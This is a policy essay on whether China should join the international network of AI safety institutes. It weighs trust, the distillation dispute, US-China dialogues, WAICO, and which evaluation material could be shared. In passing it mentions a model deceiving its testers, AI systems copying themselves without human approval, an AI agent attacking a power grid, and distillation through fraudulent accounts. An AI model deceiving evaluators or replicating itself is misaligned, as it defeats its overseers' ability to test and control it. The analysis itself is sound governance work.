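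This is a reasonable guess about how companies would behave, but Adan and colleagues give no example of a company that held back for this reason. Each agreement is also between one company and one institute, so the results need not be shared with the network. Adan and colleagues advise against giving the whole network access to unreleased models, partly because the information may be too sensitive even for some core members. They think companies cooperate with the British and American institutes largely because those governments can pressure them, and the network can't.

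If the institutes follow that advice, giving China a seat would not change what OpenAI shares with UK AISI, as long as OpenAI trusts the institute to keep its results to itself. But OpenAI might not, since China's membership would give a company lawyer one more concern when reviewing the next agreement. Because access is voluntary, the company doesn't need a very good reason to refuse.

### Speed in a small group

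Allen and Adamson of CSIS warn that expanding the network could dilute its "current nimbleness and consensus as a small group". Every extra member also takes up staff time, and the institutes had little capacity to spare when they wrote. The more established ones employed about 20 to 30 people, and annual budgets were around $10 million, though the British institute had about $65 million.

The network also worked by consensus, or by letting members opt in to what they liked. Under consensus, one delegation can hold up a text. A Chinese delegation might ask for guidance on testing political content, or the Americans might refuse to sign anything Beijing had helped draft. Either would slow the work, and the likely compromise would be vaguer than what the ten members can agree on now.

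The network's record without China gives this argument some support. Members ran three joint tests in about nine months. But they took twenty months to complete their first best practice document and left five basic questions open in the process, so keeping the group small has helped more with testing than with writing documents. Members can also choose whether to join each test, which limits the harm an uncooperative member can do. When the United States sat out the third test, the others went ahead.

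CSIS would address slowness by requiring applicants to show that they have enough expertise and capacity to contribute. Allen and Adamson note that even countries with values close to those of the current members may lack the necessary skill. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has published evaluations, and by this standard it has a better claim to membership than some of the founders had. Because their argument is about competence, it supports keeping the network small but not limiting it to like-minded countries.

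Another part of their paper does more for the case against China, although they don't use it that way. They want the United States to lead the network, because its practices will mostly affect American companies. They would also give members influence in proportion to what they contribute. China could contribute a great deal, and would then have earned a large say over practices for American companies. Anyone who shares CSIS's aim of American leadership has a reason to keep China out, however good its evaluators are. (Microsoft, one of the companies concerned, helped to fund the paper.)

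### Standing without better conduct

Membership might also give China an unearned reputation for responsibility, because the Chinese government could use it to present its developers as responsible, whatever their record on their own safety commitments. Once China had joined, the other members could no longer offer admission in exchange for better behaviour.

But the network doesn't require good conduct from anyone, and developers outside China have a patchy record too. If membership gives undeserved standing, current members benefit from it too. Members could also admit a Chinese institution on a condition similar to the one Adan and colleagues suggest for AI companies, which could join as observers only if they comply with the commitments made at the White House and in Seoul.

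A seat in the network gives the members leverage over China only if China wants one. There is no public evidence that it does, and it now has WAICO, so the members probably couldn't get much in return for offering one now.

Before the network existed, governments disagreed over whether to include China in AI safety summits. Elmgren and Guest record that some US officials reportedly opposed inviting China to Bletchley in 2023. The British organisers invited China anyway, but Adan and colleagues note that the invitation covered only some meetings. China had no representative at the virtual leaders' meeting of the Seoul summit in May 2024, according to Landi's *Safety institutes to form ‘international network’ to boost AI research and tests* (2024).

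Both sides can cite the Bletchley summit. China signed the declaration there, so its presence did not prevent an agreement. But a declaration of principles is easy to sign, and the hosts held some meetings without China even though they wanted it at the summit. Bletchley is therefore fairly weak evidence of whether evaluators would speak freely in front of Chinese colleagues.

### The distillation dispute

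In 2026 American distrust of Chinese developers centred on copying. One method is distillation, in which developers put questions to a strong "teacher" model and train a weaker "student" model on its answers. A 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University describes selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translating them with another OpenAI model, and using the resulting 10,750 examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. This example comes from The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation of November 2026 based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents.

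Distillation is legal, and developers everywhere use it, often to make cheaper versions of their own models. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' answers to train competing models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

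The US government took up the complaint in April. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, wrote in a memo that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "industrial-scale" campaigns to copy American AI models. He said the campaigns also let them strip security protocols from the copies (Eadicicco, 2026, *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in ‘industrial-scale’ campaign*). Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) reports that a House committee had advanced a bill the day before the memo that would authorise sanctions on those responsible.

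On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency issued a joint advisory claiming that six companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024. The six were Alibaba, StepFun, Z.ai and the three companies Anthropic had named, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The agencies said the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

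The next day, China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited the country's progress to its own efforts. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. Beijing had already made a counter-accusation in July, according to AFP's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026).

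These replies answer only part of the charge. Distillation may well be common practice, but that doesn't explain 24,000 fraudulent accounts, if Anthropic's count is right. Chinese officials conceded a little more in private at meetings in Chengdu in July, according to a US official who spoke to Reuters. They told American officials that they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

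The American claims also call for caution, because Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and the claim that Beijing was "likely" aware is a hedged judgement. Reuters found Chinese policy documents that encourage distillation in general, but none that instruct companies to distil American models. A US official called the copying the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Moonshot attributes the improvement in its Kimi K3 model to changes in architecture and denies that it came from distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). On balance, some Chinese companies probably broke the American companies' terms on a large scale, but the public evidence that Beijing knew is weaker.

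Even if the accusations are all true, they matter less to the network than one might expect. To distil a model, a company needs the model's answers. The accused companies allegedly got these through ordinary commercial services, and the network's meetings don't provide them. None of CnAISDA's eight institutions is among the six companies the advisory named, but the Chinese government would be an awkward sponsor for any of those institutions if it knew about the copying.

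A seat could help someone copy a model in one way, through test logs, which contain the model's answers. The pilot teams exchanged logs when they compared their work, but this gave nothing away because Meta had already published the model. Sharing logs from a closed model could help a member copy it. Joint tests can also produce many answers. In the second joint test, for cybersecurity alone, there were about 26 prompts for every o1 answer that the Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers selected. A rule against circulating logs from closed models would remove most of this danger, whoever the members were.

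### Trust without verification

Sacks gave the best-known statement of American distrust in September 2026, when he was still a top adviser to Trump on AI. On Fox News, he contrasted China with the Cold War Soviet Union and said, "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to AP's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). He was arguing against slowing down development of the most advanced AI. The objection is serious there, because if both countries promised to slow down and one secretly carried on, it would gain a lead and the other might find out too late.

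The network does not ask its members to slow down or stop doing anything else, so a Chinese institute that joined would have no commitment to break. Sacks's objection would apply if members began using the network to negotiate limits on development, but nothing in its mission statement suggests that they will.

Members would still have to trust a Chinese institute in two smaller ways, by believing the scores it reported and by relying on it to keep confidences. Where the model is open, other teams can check the scores by running the test themselves, which is more or less how Singapore's faulty arithmetic score came to light. Sacks is right on the narrower point that nobody could verify whether a Chinese delegate had gone home and repeated a British colleague's private remarks, but the same is true of delegates from every member. Members have to trust each other's delegates, and the Americans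 trust China's much less.

Sacks has not always treated distrust as a reason to avoid talking. In May 2026 he said it was "worthwhile to explore having those conversations" with China and thought the two governments might agree on cyber standards, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*. He expected limited results because the two countries still had to protect themselves from each other. That was four months before the joint advisory, and his view may have hardened since. But his May position that rivals can usefully discuss technical standards is closer to what the network does than his September remark.

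The distrust is mutual. AP reports that before Trump and Xi met in September, an account linked to Chinese state media wrote that substantive talks could begin only after the United States showed that its safety rules worked on its own companies.

### How much the members share

The arguments from national security and company access depend on the ten members sharing information with one another that they would withhold from China. Landi reported in 2024 that the institutes originally planned to share research, including details about the models they had studied. Since then, there has been little public sign of the network handling anything sensitive. When the network disclosed which models it jointly tested, they were open-weight models that Chinese evaluators could test too.

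More sensitive exchanges seem to happen outside the network. Only four of its ten members belong to the Five Eyes intelligence partnership. In June 2026, Five Eyes warned that advanced models might be able to overwhelm the cyber defences of governments and businesses within months, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* (2026). Safety institutes test for this kind of danger, but the warning came from Five Eyes rather than the network. The British and Canadian governments also chose Five Eyes channels for their sensitive reporting.

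Washington doesn't reliably share with its allies either. UK AISI temporarily lost its early access to American models in 2026. In June the US Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its most advanced models, according to a partisan source, Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). The order made no exception for citizens of friendly countries, according to the same article. Anthropic could not check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone.

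The available evidence suggests that members share sensitive findings bilaterally or through Five Eyes, if at all. They may also share some privately within the network, since an exchange of classified results would leave no public trace. If they don't, China's entry into the network would put little at risk today.

A defender of the current membership can reply that this argument considers only what members say now, but what they say depends on who might join later. If officials think China might be reading the minutes in two years, they will hold back from the start, and members will never get into the habit of speaking openly. Supplier groups, the informal clubs in which exporting states agree what to withhold from others, need similar confidence that members will keep discussions confidential. On this view, an understanding that China will stay out is valuable even before members have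 shared any secrets.

This account of how officials behave seems plausible, but the network has never offered its members such an understanding. Its mission statement excludes no state, and Adan and colleagues noted in 2024 that it had no formal procedure for deciding who was eligible. American policy has given the members good practical reasons to expect China to stay out, yet in February 2026, fifteen months after their first meeting, they still hadn't agreed on what information evaluators should share. Perhaps candour takes longer to develop. Or fear of a future Chinese member may never have been the main obstacle, and secrecy laws and the wishes of companies may matter more. If the members started testing unreleased closed models together, their logs and minutes would contain information worth hiding, and the defenders' reply would become much stronger.

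## The case that other channels matter more than membership

The network's members seem to take their most sensitive findings elsewhere, so China may not miss much by staying outside. On the third view, which builds on this point, no country's absence can matter much, because the network writes guidance for evaluators and has no power over developers. Governments would therefore do better to put their effort into channels that already include China.

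Hardly anyone has argued specifically that other channels matter more than membership of the network. The people who come closest are defending some other channel. According to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026), former US officials think that AI safety talks with Beijing give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Their argument is about monitoring a rival, not about common test methods. China's foreign ministry puts the United Nations at the centre of AI governance but also wants to keep talking to Washington, as its spokesman Guo Jiakun said in September (Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026), in Japanese). In October, 400 scientists made a different proposal, calling for an international body.

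Supporters of this view disagree about which channel matters. Michael Kratsios of the White House supports dialogue with China but rejects "a globalist scheme of control", and he would presumably count the scientists' proposal as one. The strength of the third view therefore depends on which channel someone has in mind.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and the two sides held the first round in May 2024, according to CGAIG, a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai. They seem to have had different aims. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, apparently describing that round, says the National Security Council and the State Department led for the United States and treated the talks as a way to manage specific risks. China brought its science,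 planning, internet and industry agencies in supporting roles, and saw the talks more as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks.

No further round is known to have followed under Biden. In May 2026 Xi and Donald Trump agreed in Beijing to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed in The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*. In September they agreed to establish one. The two countries had then agreed three times in under three years to begin talks on AI, which suggests that agreeing to talks is easier than holding them.

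The September agreement followed discussions of AI between Chinese and American teams during trade negotiations shortly before Xi's visit to Washington (Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)). At the end of the visit, the White House announced an incident channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, as Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the same two agreements but uses "AI" instead of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The matching accounts have some value because both governments can be held to what they announced.

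The two governments announced very little about how the incident channel would work, and the White House did not define an incident. Stan reports that before the summit, American officials had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that amount to national security threats. That would probably cover an AI agent attacking a power grid, but it might not cover a laboratory finding that its new model deceives its testers, which foreign developers would badly want to know. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), nobody has made clear what each side would tell the other. A bare warning is useful, but engineers abroad can do much more if they also learn which model is involved and how it gained access.

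In November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to set up, so it may not be working yet. It also connects only two governments, which means a third country under attack would depend on one of them to pass the warning on.

### Bessent's promise on testing

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent, in remarks prepared for the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November 2026, said the two sides expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This statement is the most important one for the third view because the network exists to compare testing practices. If American and Chinese officials do that between themselves, the strongest argument for giving China a seat becomes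 much weaker.

Bessent expressed only an expectation, and it was limited to practices. Two governments can explain how they test unreleased models without sharing any models or results. Some of what they explained would already be public, because the network has published its first guidance. The exchange would add most on questions the published guidance does not cover, such as why a Chinese team's scores differed from an American team's on the same open-weight model. Nothing Bessent said suggests that he had anything so detailed in mind.

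The main official account of the next summit also doesn't include the same promise from the Chinese side. Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to communicate and coordinate on AI's safety risks, but it doesn't mention testing.

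The dialogue's next round was the obvious place to begin the exchange, but the dialogue's timetable has been unclear throughout. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the first meeting would take place and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred the reporter to the responsible department (华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*, a Chinese financial news report). *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, treats the September talks as the first round, chaired by Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng. It says both sides had confirmed the next round for 27 November and were preparing it within their trade negotiations.

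It is still unknown whether the round went ahead or what it produced, and only UDN has reported its date. The evidence therefore does not support the claim that the dialogue has already replaced the network's work on test methods.

### An unwritten understanding on military decisions

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told the American broadcaster CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human control of military AI. He called the agreement one of the trip's main achievements, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

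His description contains two different rules. One is that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the other is that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first rule would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the second might cover only the start of a large operation. The difference is important to anyone writing orders for an army. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would operate or how anyone would monitor compliance.

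VOA reports that neither rule appeared in a written statement after the talks. According to Xinhua, Xi said that AI should always remain under human control, which is compatible with Bessent's version but doesn't mention military decisions. Both governments' published accounts do confirm an earlier, narrower agreement, which Xi and Biden reached in Lima in November 2024, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding would go much further, but for now its only source is one American official.

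Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to help it decide faster than its opponents. He agreed with the leaders that commanders under wartime pressure could drift into deferring to AI unless someone defines which decisions people must make. He also pointed out that there are still few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Officials would need such scenarios to turn Bessent's sentence into rules.

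Even a well-drafted rule of this kind would do little to advance the four jobs of AI safety governance. The network does not deal with military command, so the Shenzhen understanding adds to its work and can't replace it. The understanding does support the third view in one respect, because a group of evaluators could never have negotiated it, with or without a Chinese member.

### The International AI Safety Report and the United Nations

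China takes part in two efforts to establish what is known about AI risks. The older is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley summit in 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The report reviews published research on what general-purpose AI can do, what could go wrong, and which precautions work, but makes no policy recommendations.

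About thirty governments, along with the EU, the UN and the OECD, nominated members of the advisory panel for the report's first edition. China nominated Zeng Yi, who is prominent in CnAISDA, China's counterpart to an AI safety institute. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin served as senior advisers. Both had publicly urged China to take part in the network, so some of the Chinese scientists most interested in China joining already had a role in the report.

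The report can give officials in both countries the same summary of the evidence, which helps when they discuss terms such as "loss of control". But it includes no tests of its own. It can't assess a Chinese model if nobody has published a careful evaluation of it, and it can't establish whether two laboratories got different results because of the models or because of the elicitation.

The UN General Assembly created two further bodies in August 2025, both limited to non-military AI. One is a scientific panel of forty experts, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence each year. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which governments and others discuss how to respond. The Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026, with two Chinese experts among its members. The United States was one of only two countries to vote against the list.

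The UN bodies include China and many other countries outside the network, and they would suit a Chinese government that complains about "small circles". But the US, which has most of the leading developers, is hostile to the UN route and reluctant to take part. Stan reports that after the September summit Kratsios wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". At Shenzhen, Trump restated his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation". The UN can hold discussions without US approval, but it can hardly get American companies to follow the results.

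### WAICO

WAICO, the intergovernmental organisation in Shanghai, is the channel China influences most. Premier Li Qiang proposed it at Shanghai's annual AI conference in July 2025, a year before its founding, and twenty-nine countries have signed the agreement with China. Chinese officials promoted it mainly as a way to spread the benefits of AI to developing countries and to coordinate governments' rules.

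Those aims overlap only slightly with the network's. A country that wants cheap models and trained engineers has good reasons to join WAICO even if it has no interest in how testers extract an answer from a model's output. WAICO was four months old in November 2026, and there is no public sign yet of it testing models. The Chinese project closest to the network's work is a separate one, the Geneva initiative on shared evaluation resources from CAICT, the state-linked think tank.

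The network's founders may have brought WAICO about by leaving China out. The timing allows it, since Li made his proposal eight months after the network's first meeting. Chinese officials also regularly complain about exclusion. They were still doing so in November 2026, when Mao responded to a question about a declaration on AI that the United States had signed with nine other countries by saying that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed and exclusive circles (第一财经's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026), a Chinese business news report).

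But China's ambitions in AI governance are older than the network. Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit and more than a year before the network first met. The initiative called for a larger voice for developing countries and for discussion of a new international body within the UN framework. In July 2024 China sponsored a General Assembly resolution on helping poorer countries build up their AI. WAICO looks much more like a continuation of this programme than a response to the network's meeting in San Francisco.

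China has also founded rival institutions while belonging to the established ones. It was a member of both the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank when it set up the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in 2016. China would very probably have founded WAICO even if it had been in the network, because a seat in a group led by Britain and America would have been a poor substitute for an organisation with its headquarters in Shanghai. Exclusion may have made it easier to recruit members, because China could cite the network when it complained about closed clubs.

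### Scientists and former officials

The unofficial meetings are older than most of the official ones and have been more regular. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University began working on AI with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, in October 2019, according to the center's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026). A thirteenth round of dialogue on AI and international security took place in Dubai in November 2025, with more than thirty participants. The speakers included Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official.

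The Dubai group worked on a scheme for sorting AI risks into tiers. Its members discussed what to do in particular scenarios, which helped them understand what the other side means by "loss of control", according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025). An incident channel will need this kind of groundwork. If a Chinese official reports a loss of control and the American who answers takes the phrase to mean something milder, the warning may be wasted.

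The dialogues that Bengio, Yao and other scientists began in 2023 have gone further towards rules for developers. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed red lines for AI systems, including copying or improving themselves without explicit human approval and helping someone build weapons of mass destruction. The signatories can't impose these on anyone, but a government could use part of the text as a starting point for its own rules.

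In "track 1.5" meetings, which fall between these two kinds, officials meet people from outside government. Chinese agencies, think tanks and the Asia Society, an American organisation, took part in a third China-US dialogue of this type in Beijing in August 2026. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) reports that AI was one subject among several. An agenda that also covers trade and political trust leaves little time for evaluation methods.

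### Which channel does which job

Set against the four jobs of governance, the channels look like this as of November 2026.

| Channel | Finding dangerous capabilities | Making test results comparable | Warning of incidents | Agreeing on practices for developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network, without China | Indirectly, through better methods | Its main work | Not at present | Guidance for evaluators only |
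| US-China dialogue and incident channel | No | Bessent expects an exchange; none known | Agreed, but undefined | Nothing agreed |
| International AI Safety Report | Reviews others' findings | No | No | No recommendations |
| UN panel and dialogue | Reviews others' findings | No | No | Discussion only |
| WAICO | No public sign | No public sign | No public sign | Coordination of rules is an aim |
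| Unofficial meetings | No | Shared terms, no tests | Personal contacts | Proposals |

The third view is strongest on incident warnings. The United States and China, which have the most powerful AI industries, have agreed to warn each other, while the network's members have never set out to do this as a group. For this purpose, even a vague channel between the two governments is more useful than China joining the network.

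The view is much weaker on test results. No channel that includes China is known to have had two teams run the same test and work out why their scores differed. The Bessent exchange could change this, but it would still leave out the network's other nine members. Those members would have to rely on American officials to share what they learned, and Washington has not reliably provided even access to American models.

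Finding dangerous capabilities still depends on institutes and companies with access to the model. Diplomacy cannot replace their work, although a government can order or persuade a developer to give an institute access.

### When relations turn bad

Skeptics of leaders' dialogues object that the talks stop when relations worsen and that the participants don't know how to test an AI model.

The gap after May 2024 gives the first complaint some support. There is no public record of another government round until the talks of September 2026, more than two years later, while the unofficial dialogue reached its thirteenth round in that time. The current talks are also closely tied to trade. Bessent leads for the United States on relations with China generally. His department, the Treasury, worked with the National Security Council to direct and write the chip restrictions that Washington announced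 three days before the Shenzhen summit, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. So the department that is supposed to build trust with Beijing over AI safety is also restricting China's access to AI chips.

Xi and Trump met as planned, and the Chinese side promised more cooperation on AI, though the leaders announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). But the Chinese commerce ministry was threatening countermeasures, and the trade truce between the two countries runs only until 10 January 2027 (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). If the truce lapses, the AI dialogue could easily lapse too, because the same officials run both. The network isn't connected to tariffs, and it kept meeting through a change of American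 administration and a change of name.

Defenders of the leaders' talks reply that only governments can bind anyone. This is true, and it is the best argument for the third view. Xi can require Chinese developers to take a precaution that a network of evaluators could only recommend, and most new public-facing models in China must already pass government tests. Trump's administration showed in September 2026 that it could get OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from outside testers.

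But the leaders have so far used hardly any of this power on each other's behalf. The incident channel has no published terms, and the military understanding has no published text. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead. Mint, citing Fox News, reports that he said after Shenzhen that both he and Xi want AI regulation. He may want it, but he condemned international AI regulation the same week.

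The complaint about technical staff is easier to answer, since a treasury secretary can bring experts along. The natural American choice would be staff from CAISI, the American institute, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary has differed with Bessent over chips, so Bessent might not get them just by asking. China also has such experts, at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and elsewhere. Bessent's exchange would need people like these, and they would then compare methods in person in Washington or Beijing while the network kept meeting without China.

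## What could be shared with China, and under what form of membership

If American and Chinese evaluators meet, in the network or in the exchange Bessent expects, someone has to decide beforehand what they may tell each other. Supporters of Chinese membership assume that institutes can share safety knowledge without helping a rival build stronger or more dangerous AI, and opponents doubt it. Each side is right about some of the information an institute holds, which ranges from a hiring plan to a prompt that gets a model to write working attack code.

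### Sorting what an institute knows

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?*, argues that the British and American institutes should by default share information that contains no company secrets and that, if leaked, could not help someone build a more capable model or misuse an existing one. She would have them withhold information that fails either test from the network, though they might still give it to a close ally. They should decide unclear cases one at a time.

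By default she would share lessons about running an institute, standards for testing and risk management, test software, and definitions of an AI incident. Her doubtful cases include detailed test methods, unfinished research, forecasts of what models will be able to do, and test results that an institute shares only after a model's release. She would withhold test results from before a model's release, access to unreleased models, developers' trade secrets, and reports of cyberattacks on AI companies.

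Adan and colleagues give a similar list of low-risk information, but they adapted it from Thurnherr's then-unpublished paper, so it adds little independent support. Thurnherr was also advising two institutes on what to tell their partners. Her question about leaks gets harder if a Chinese institution is one of the recipients, because the rival that Washington worries about would receive the information directly. The answers on that stricter basis are roughly as follows.

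| Information | Value for safety | What it could give away | Share with China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional lessons | Modest; saves new institutes time | Almost nothing | Yes |
| Incident definitions | High; a warning system needs them | Almost nothing | Yes |
| Test standards | High; they make scores comparable | Little | Yes |
| Test software | High; removes one cause of differing scores | Little, if the code is open | Yes |
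| Task sets | High | Depends on the subject; developers can also train on leaked questions | Harmless subjects only |
| Elicitation methods | High; weak elicitation hides danger | Ways to get more out of any model | General advice only |
| Results | High | Weak points, company secrets, the model's own answers | Summaries after release; more for open-weight models |
| Access to unreleased models | Highest for finding dangers early | The model's abilities, before rivals have seen them | No |

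Most of the information that is safest to share with China is already public, so China can already use it. The network publishes its guidance, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory didn't need anyone's permission to use the British test software. Canada's institute urged more openness about methods in July 2026, which would make more information public. Unreleased American models are among the least safe things to share, and most of the network's ten members don't get to see them either.

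So a seat would matter mainly for the material in between, such as drafts of guidance, logs from tests on open-weight models, private sets of harmless questions, and frank accounts of what went wrong in a test. The pilot teams used this kind of material to reconcile their arithmetic scores.

Even harmless task sets need some care, because a model that has seen the questions in training will score too well. Testers therefore keep some questions private. Adan and colleagues describe the Shanghai laboratory's purpose as supporting the Chinese AI industry and producing technical breakthroughs, and safety is not its main focus. The laboratory would be a capable partner in a joint test, but that purpose makes it an awkward choice to hold the private questions. A Chinese body that only tests models would suit that role better.

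Incident definitions are probably the best item in the table to share with China. Sharing them carries no risk, and Washington and Beijing have agreed on an incident channel without publicly defining an incident. But a detailed report of how someone broke into an AI company would help other thieves do the same, so Thurnherr would withhold it even from the network, though she thinks institutes might share less detailed versions.

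### When safety research helps a rival

Ben Bucknall and 21 co-authors, including Thurnherr and Yoshua Bengio, looked at joint research more broadly in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*. They considered four ways it could go wrong for a country:

- The work could advance the most capable AI everywhere.
- It could help the rival catch up or pull ahead.
- It could expose secrets from outside AI, such as weaknesses in the country's digital infrastructure.
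- The rival could abuse its access, for example by hiding a back door in shared software.

They then rated four areas of work against these risks. Protocols, meaning written procedures and best practices, were rated safest, with minimal risk on every count, because writing down what both sides already know reveals little. Verification research came next. It can be limited to checking claims that both sides already know about, although an inspector in a data centre might learn about its security systems. Evaluations and shared infrastructure, such as software and computing power, were riskier.

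That ranking weakens the case for including China in the network, because evaluation is the network's main work. But none of the sixteen ratings is higher than moderate, and Bucknall and colleagues say that rivals need not avoid the two harder areas. Within evaluation, they see less risk in testing for false or biased content, which requires no secret knowledge, and in basic research on what makes a test reliable. They also think cooperation would be especially useful for testing models in many languages.

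The network's guidance documents count as protocols and its joint tests as evaluations. A Chinese delegate could therefore help write guidance at very little risk, but China's absence also matters least here, since anyone can read the finished document. Joint testing carries more risk but offers more benefit. Writing protocols also has a political problem, because states and companies often use standard-setting to promote their own interests. Bucknall and colleagues give Chinese examples, though they consider Chinese misuse of the process an exception.

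Safety and capability are hardest to separate in elicitation. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and some reasoning models now have the instruction built into their standing prompt. The American team used the same technique in the network's pilot, but it was already widely known. If an institute discovered an equally effective new technique and shared it with a rival, it would help the rival build better products as well as better tests.

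A developer who wants a model to have a dangerous skill can also use a reliable test of that skill to check whether training is working, even without learning the elicitation method.

These ratings are judgements about the nature of each kind of work and are not based on experiments or records of past leaks. Bucknall and colleagues did not weigh the benefits of cooperation against the risks. They wrote in April 2025, before the distillation dispute, and an American official making the same table today would probably rate several of the risks higher.

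### A cyber evaluation, part by part

Suppose the British institute tests an unreleased American model to find out whether the model could help someone with little training break into a company's computers. "Nobody" in the table means nobody beyond the institute, its government and the developer.

| Part of the evaluation | Who could have it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The question and the scoring rules | Every member and China | They reveal no method of attack |
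| Software that runs and records the tasks | Every member and China | The institute already gives it away |
| Old hacking puzzles | Every member and China | The solutions are public |
| New hacking puzzles | Every member, but not China | Developers could train on them |
| General advice, such as how long to let the model work and which faults spoil a run | Every member and China | It helps testers far more than attackers |
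| The prompts and tools that worked best | Nobody, or one close ally | They make the model a better hacker |
| A replica of a real power company's network | Nobody | It is a map for an attacker |
| The overall result, before release | Nobody | The developer showed the model in confidence |
| The overall result, after release | Every member and China, if the developer agrees | Users everywhere face the same risk |
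| Full transcripts | Nobody | They contain attack code and the model's answers |

Several of these rows are debatable. A cautious official might keep the new puzzles from half the members as well as from China, and a generous one might show a few to a Chinese team. Still, few parts seem safe to give to all nine of the institute's partners but not to China, because most are either harmless enough to share with anyone or too dangerous to share with all nine.

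With the parts marked for China, a Chinese team could run a similar test on a Chinese model, and British evaluators could interpret the score. The team could not reproduce the British result for the American model or learn how to make that model attack anything. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, Chinese researchers have published their own, more realistic benchmarks of how far language models could assist cyberattacks, so the team might not need the British puzzles, and the researchers would have something to offer in return.

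The answers change a little if the model is open-weight. The weights are public, so a Chinese team could run the whole test itself and compare the results line by line. But the best attack prompts become more dangerous to share, because nobody can add a safeguard to the copies already in use.

If the model also finds an unknown flaw in widely used software, the institute should tell the software's maker, who can repair it for users in every country. China would get most of the safety benefit without being told about the test.

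### Nuclear locks and laboratory visits

The United States faced a similar choice during the Cold War. In the early 1960s it began fitting its nuclear weapons with permissive action links, coded locks that prevent anyone from setting off a weapon without authority. It wanted Soviet weapons to have them too, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could have started a nuclear war.

Bucknall and colleagues write that the United States shared "basic designs" for the locks with the Soviet Union, but their source, Jeffrey Ding's article *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), says that the United States shared only the general concept. Some of the sharing was public. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a speech at an arms control symposium. If Ding is right, the American example supports sharing roughly the level of detail already in the network's guidance,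 but offers little evidence on whether to hand over working methods.

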